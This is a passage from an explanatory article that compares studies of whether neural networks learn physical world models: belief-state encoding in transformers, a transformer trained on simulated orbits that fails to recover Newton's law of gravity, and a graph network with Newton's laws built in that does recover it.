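The choice of hidden states is not unique either, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same tokens. Shai and colleagues expect to find the geometry of the smallest one, because every process has a standard representation based on the probabilities of all its possible futures. However, accuracy does not require a linear encoding, since they cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which solves the second process perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. They also cite Keenan Pepper's finding that recurrent networks trained on the same processes do encode the beliefs.

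These experiments used processes with at most five hidden states and three tokens. For board games or ordinary language, the beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could store them only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the encoded beliefs to update its predictions.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, provide the strongest evidence against inferring from accurate predictions that a network has learned a physical model. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The transformer received positions at intervals of one week or six months and predicted the next positions. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999.

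They tested whether the network would rely on Newton's variables when learning a new task. They created 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labelled with a weighted sum of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset by continuing its training on the new labels. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model to predict the same labels from the true variables.

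The network's copies often gave different predictions for inputs with similar states, and often gave similar predictions for inputs whose states were very different. If the network had generalized from the state variables, as the oracle did, its copies should have consistently given similar predictions for inputs with similar states.

The next test used gravitational force. The fine-tuned network was given 1% of the true force vectors for our solar system and predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The table shows the laws recovered from five samples.

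| Sample | Recovered law, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five laws do not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics and behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

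The second part of that conclusion goes too far. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and each sample is 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, so the five formulas describe the same function. Their differences show that no short formula fits it reliably, not that the network switches between laws.

The wide range of the forces may also have made the task harder. They span about nine orders of magnitude over the sampled masses and distances, and a network trained to reduce squared error can get the small ones wrong with little effect on its loss. The oracle did not have this problem, because it averaged the forces at the two most similar training states. But the force vectors were also wrong, even though the researchers had rescaled them to a maximum length of 1 for each orbit, so scale cannot explain the whole failure.

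Another difficulty is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have learned to infer that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions around their common centre reveal both masses. That network still failed, and the law recovered from it was F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

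The choice of coordinates affects the first test more than the others. Given the star's mass, a planet's position and velocity determine the size, shape and orientation of its orbit and its place on it, and vice versa. A network could use these geometric variables, as Kepler did before Newton, and predict orbits perfectly. A weighted sum of velocities would then be a complicated function of these variables and hard to learn from 100 examples. The test would correctly show that the network does not favour Newton's coordinates, but the network could still hold equivalent information.

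Vafa and colleagues did not examine hidden states. A regression like the one Shai and colleagues used might well recover position and velocity from the transformer, since velocity is nearly a weighted sum of recent inputs. The two studies are therefore compatible. Shai and colleagues show that a network can encode a model's variables, and Vafa and colleagues show that a network can predict accurately and still not rely on such variables in new tasks.

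The same paper's results on the board game Othello suggest a possible reason. Networks trained to predict moves tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal. In the second process studied by Shai and colleagues, the final layer also failed to preserve all the distinctions between beliefs. Fine-tuning may favour whatever is most accessible near the output.

### A network with Newton's laws built in

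Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues did recover the law of gravity in an earlier study, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They used NASA data on the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and their larger moons), training on 30 years of data at half-hour steps and testing on the next three years.

Their graph network has a node for each body and an edge between every pair. One small network, the edge function, computes a vector for each pair from the bodies' separation and node values. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already pointed out that this design matches classical mechanics, with the edge vectors as forces and their sum as the net force. Lemos and colleagues made the match exact by giving the two bodies in a pair equal and opposite vectors, as Newton's third law requires, and dividing each body's total by a trainable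 number v to get its acceleration, as his second law requires.

These constraints remove almost all the freedom to change coordinates. If a_ij is the acceleration that body j causes in body i, equal and opposite forces require

v_i |a_ij| = v_j |a_ji|

The ratio v_i/v_j must therefore equal |a_ji|/|a_ij|, which is the ratio of the two masses. Multiplying every v and every edge vector by the same constant would leave the accelerations unchanged, so the researchers fixed the Sun's value at 1. With that value fixed, v must be the mass relative to the Sun, and the edge vector must be the force.

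Symbolic regression on 500 outputs of the edge function gave

F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³

where **r** is the separation vector, so the force falls with the square of the distance. The learned masses had an average error of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits became more accurate than the network's own.

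The remaining errors follow from the same equation. If a body is too light or too distant to move the others measurably, |a_ji| is close to zero and the data cannot determine its mass. Lemos and colleagues found larger errors for such bodies, including Mercury, Venus and small moons such as Phoebe. Analyzing the hidden values cannot recover a variable that has no measurable effect on the data.

### What accounts for the contrast

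| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One real solar system | Ten million simulated systems |
| Training target | Acceleration | Next position |
| Physics built into the network | Pairwise forces, Newton's second and third laws | None |
| Masses | One trainable number per body | The network must infer them for each system |
| Errors that training reduces | Relative errors in acceleration | Errors in position, then squared errors in force |
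| What the formula describes | The edge function inside the network | Predictions after fine-tuning |

The architecture is probably the most important difference. Lemos and colleagues say their result was possible only because they built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. Their network has a specific place where the force must appear, whereas a transformer can spread equivalent information across its layers in any coordinates. Vafa and colleagues also attribute the contrast to the built-in physics, and call building in physics a promising way to improve such models.

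The training target also matters. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so Lemos and colleagues came close to training on the force itself. The network had to divide each body's total acceleration into contributions from the other bodies. Predicting a planet's next position requires much less, because it can be done from the ellipse and the timing without knowing why planets follow ellipses.

Finally, the two studies tested different things. Lemos and colleagues looked for the law inside the network, on the task it was trained for, and used logarithms and relative errors to handle the wide range of forces. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the law emerged in a new task after limited fine-tuning. The graph network might also do badly if fine-tuned on an unrelated quantity, and the transformer might do better if trained to predict acceleration.

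The studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes. Training the transformer on accelerations, or removing the third law from the graph network, would isolate one difference at a time.
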